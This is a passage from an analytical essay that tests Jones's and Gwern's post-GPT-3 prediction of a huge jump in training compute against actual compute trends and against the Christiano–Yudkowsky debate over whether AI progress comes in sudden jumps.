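Both models are close to what one would have predicted from steady growth of four to five times a year. Jones had expected a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP much sooner, within "months", and later said that this could reasonably mean eighteen months at most, which would have ended in January 2022. By then, fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The predicted run would have used about ten times as much compute as the trend implied, putting its developer roughly 20 months ahead.

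Jones was predicting that a company would use 100 times as much compute as the largest training run to date, which would have meant solving engineering problems that nobody had yet faced. OpenAI had recently made a larger jump between its own models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it was mostly catching up with the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

### How Jones and Gwern changed their minds

About nine months after the essay, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones agreed, called the essay "shrill" and regretted not making more precise predictions. GPT-3 had led Jones to drop everything and work on AI safety, and Jones had wrongly assumed that others would react about as strongly. Jones still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold larger run within 18 months. That is hardly faster than the usual trend, since fourfold yearly growth produces a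 tenfold increase in 20 months.

But Jones still believed in the overhang. Jones thought AI projects could have had vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought." Jones had worried about what such a large jump might produce, and so was not unhappy about this.

Gwern had been more doubtful from the start about whether GPT-3 would set off a race. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3's release, Gwern could not name another standard language model with more than 17 billion parameters. But two years after GPT-3, Gwern thought Google Brain and DeepMind had made an enormous shift toward scaling, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Gwern also predicted that $10 million training runs would become increasingly ordinary.

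Gwern's worst prediction was that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew so many users that its rivals rushed to follow. Gwern later called it a "Sputnik moment" and said nobody had foreseen it, even at OpenAI. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient website. This weakens the case that companies should have trained a much larger model in 2020, because a better way of using language models was part of what later made them so valuable.

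### Does the missed jump count against the overhang?

Jones claimed that companies could train a model 100 times as large as GPT-3, and that they would do so after seeing GPT-3. The second claim was wrong, but the first could still be true, because an overhang is unused capacity. If a company had made the jump in 2021, the overhang would have disappeared.

Counting every year without a jump as further evidence of an overhang would make the overhang impossible to disprove. The period after companies became willing to spend is more informative. The largest runs stayed near the trend even after Google's laboratories changed their minds, although GPT-4's estimated cost was still tiny compared with a large company's budget. If disbelief had been the main constraint, the runs should have grown much faster, so chip supply, engineering or a preference for testing each step before paying for the next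 must also have held companies back.

Growth might have slowed if Google's laboratories had remained skeptical, and their change of mind may have kept it at four to five times a year. In that case, belief could have had a large effect even though growth stayed steady. Still, the record gives little support to the idea that a developer could have carried out a run 100 times as large in 2020 just by deciding to. A jump of five or ten times seems much more plausible, because it would have needed only 2,500 to 5,000 V100s for a year and could have used methods closer to those that had already worked for GPT-3.

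Jones's overhang is also compatible with Epoch AI's suggestion that an overhang ended around 2018. Epoch AI meant computing power that was already available, while Jones meant money that could buy new clusters. By 2020 developers could have used up the available computing power while a lot of the money remained unspent.

### Where Christiano expects jumps

Whether one developer could get far ahead was central to the 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November (MIRI 2021). Christiano accepts that large jumps happen in fields where people have spent little, but thinks they are much rarer in industries where many well-funded competitors have already found the easy improvements.

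Christiano's main example is Go. Before DeepMind started working on it, a single programmer could write one of the best Go programs. DeepMind then brought in a large team and far more computing power. By Christiano's rough estimate, its best program ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He thinks this normally happens when a large laboratory enters a field that individuals had led, and that investment far below trillions of dollars is enough to rule out such jumps.

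Yudkowsky was suspicious of this account because Christiano measured progress in handicap stones, and someone looking back can usually find a measure that makes a jump look smoother. He also had broader objections, besides the point about company boards mentioned earlier:

- Heavy investment in an industry doesn't mean heavy investment in every part of it. The crucial system could come from what Yudkowsky called a "weird outskirt", where somebody spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million.
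- Sensible investors don't reliably act early. Yudkowsky pointed out that even stock markets, where anyone can trade, had reacted late to Covid and to trouble at the Chinese property company Evergrande.
- Regulation may keep moderately capable AI from earning much. Investors would then have no profits to draw them in before a far more powerful system appeared.
- Smooth improvement in a technology can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If the ratio between them is 0.999, the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 it keeps growing.

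Only the first two objections depend on whether investors neglected AI, and Jones's forecast is a good test of them. After GPT-3, companies were slower to invest than Jones thought sensible, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about investors. But no company took advantage of this to get 100 times ahead, and growth stayed close to the trend, as Christiano would expect.

GPT-3 is harder to classify. Christiano said it was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. A participant in the discussion that followed estimated from a standard test of text prediction that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. Gwern objected that such scores can't predict when a model will become able to learn a task from a few examples, which was the most surprising thing about GPT-3. Both are right, because the improvement in prediction error was modest but nobody seems to have forecast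 how useful the result would be.

### What kind of field was AI from 2012 to 2019?

In 2012, neural-network research was clearly the sort of field in which Christiano expects jumps. A graduate student trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. Gwern notes that Moravec had predicted roughly this in 1998. Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough for impressive AI well before it appeared, but he thought their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI researchers would have to wait until a computer costing about $1,000 was good enough. If so, the low starting point came partly from how institutions allocated their computers, and is weak evidence about what AI research deserved.

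For the end of the decade, the answer depends on what counts as the field. A commenter on the debate criticized Christiano's whole approach because, after any surprise, one can say that the industry was crowded but few people were working on the method that succeeded. Christiano replied that a neglected method sometimes overtakes the best existing ones at something people care about, but that this accounts for a small share of progress. He argued that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, and that in an important field, people notice and invest before the new method pulls ahead.

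In 2019, hardly anyone was competing to train the largest general language model, so a small team could raise the amount of compute more than a hundredfold in 15 months. By contrast, thousands of researchers were competing to improve image recognition and translation, so one company was unlikely to get years ahead in those areas with a clever idea. GPT-3's training run was also a tiny part of the field's spending. Christiano put research and development spending on AI at roughly $10 billion a year in 2021, and even at $5 million, the run would be 0.05% of that.

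The largest training runs could grow quickly while one company still had room to jump ahead of the others, just as a large gap in spending can last through years of fast growth. That room was greatest in fields where few companies were trying. DeepMind used it to get about ten years ahead in Go. OpenAI used some of it in language, and its rivals had begun to catch up within two years.

Christiano's prediction of gradual progress depends on companies noticing promising methods before one developer gets too far ahead. It concerns a later period, so it could hold even if companies weren't yet spending heavily on every relevant technology in 2019. The response to GPT-3 is mixed evidence about whether companies notice soon enough. Google took about two years to change course, which was fast enough to keep OpenAI's lead short, but the same delay could matter much more if a two-year lead were enough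 to build something dangerous.
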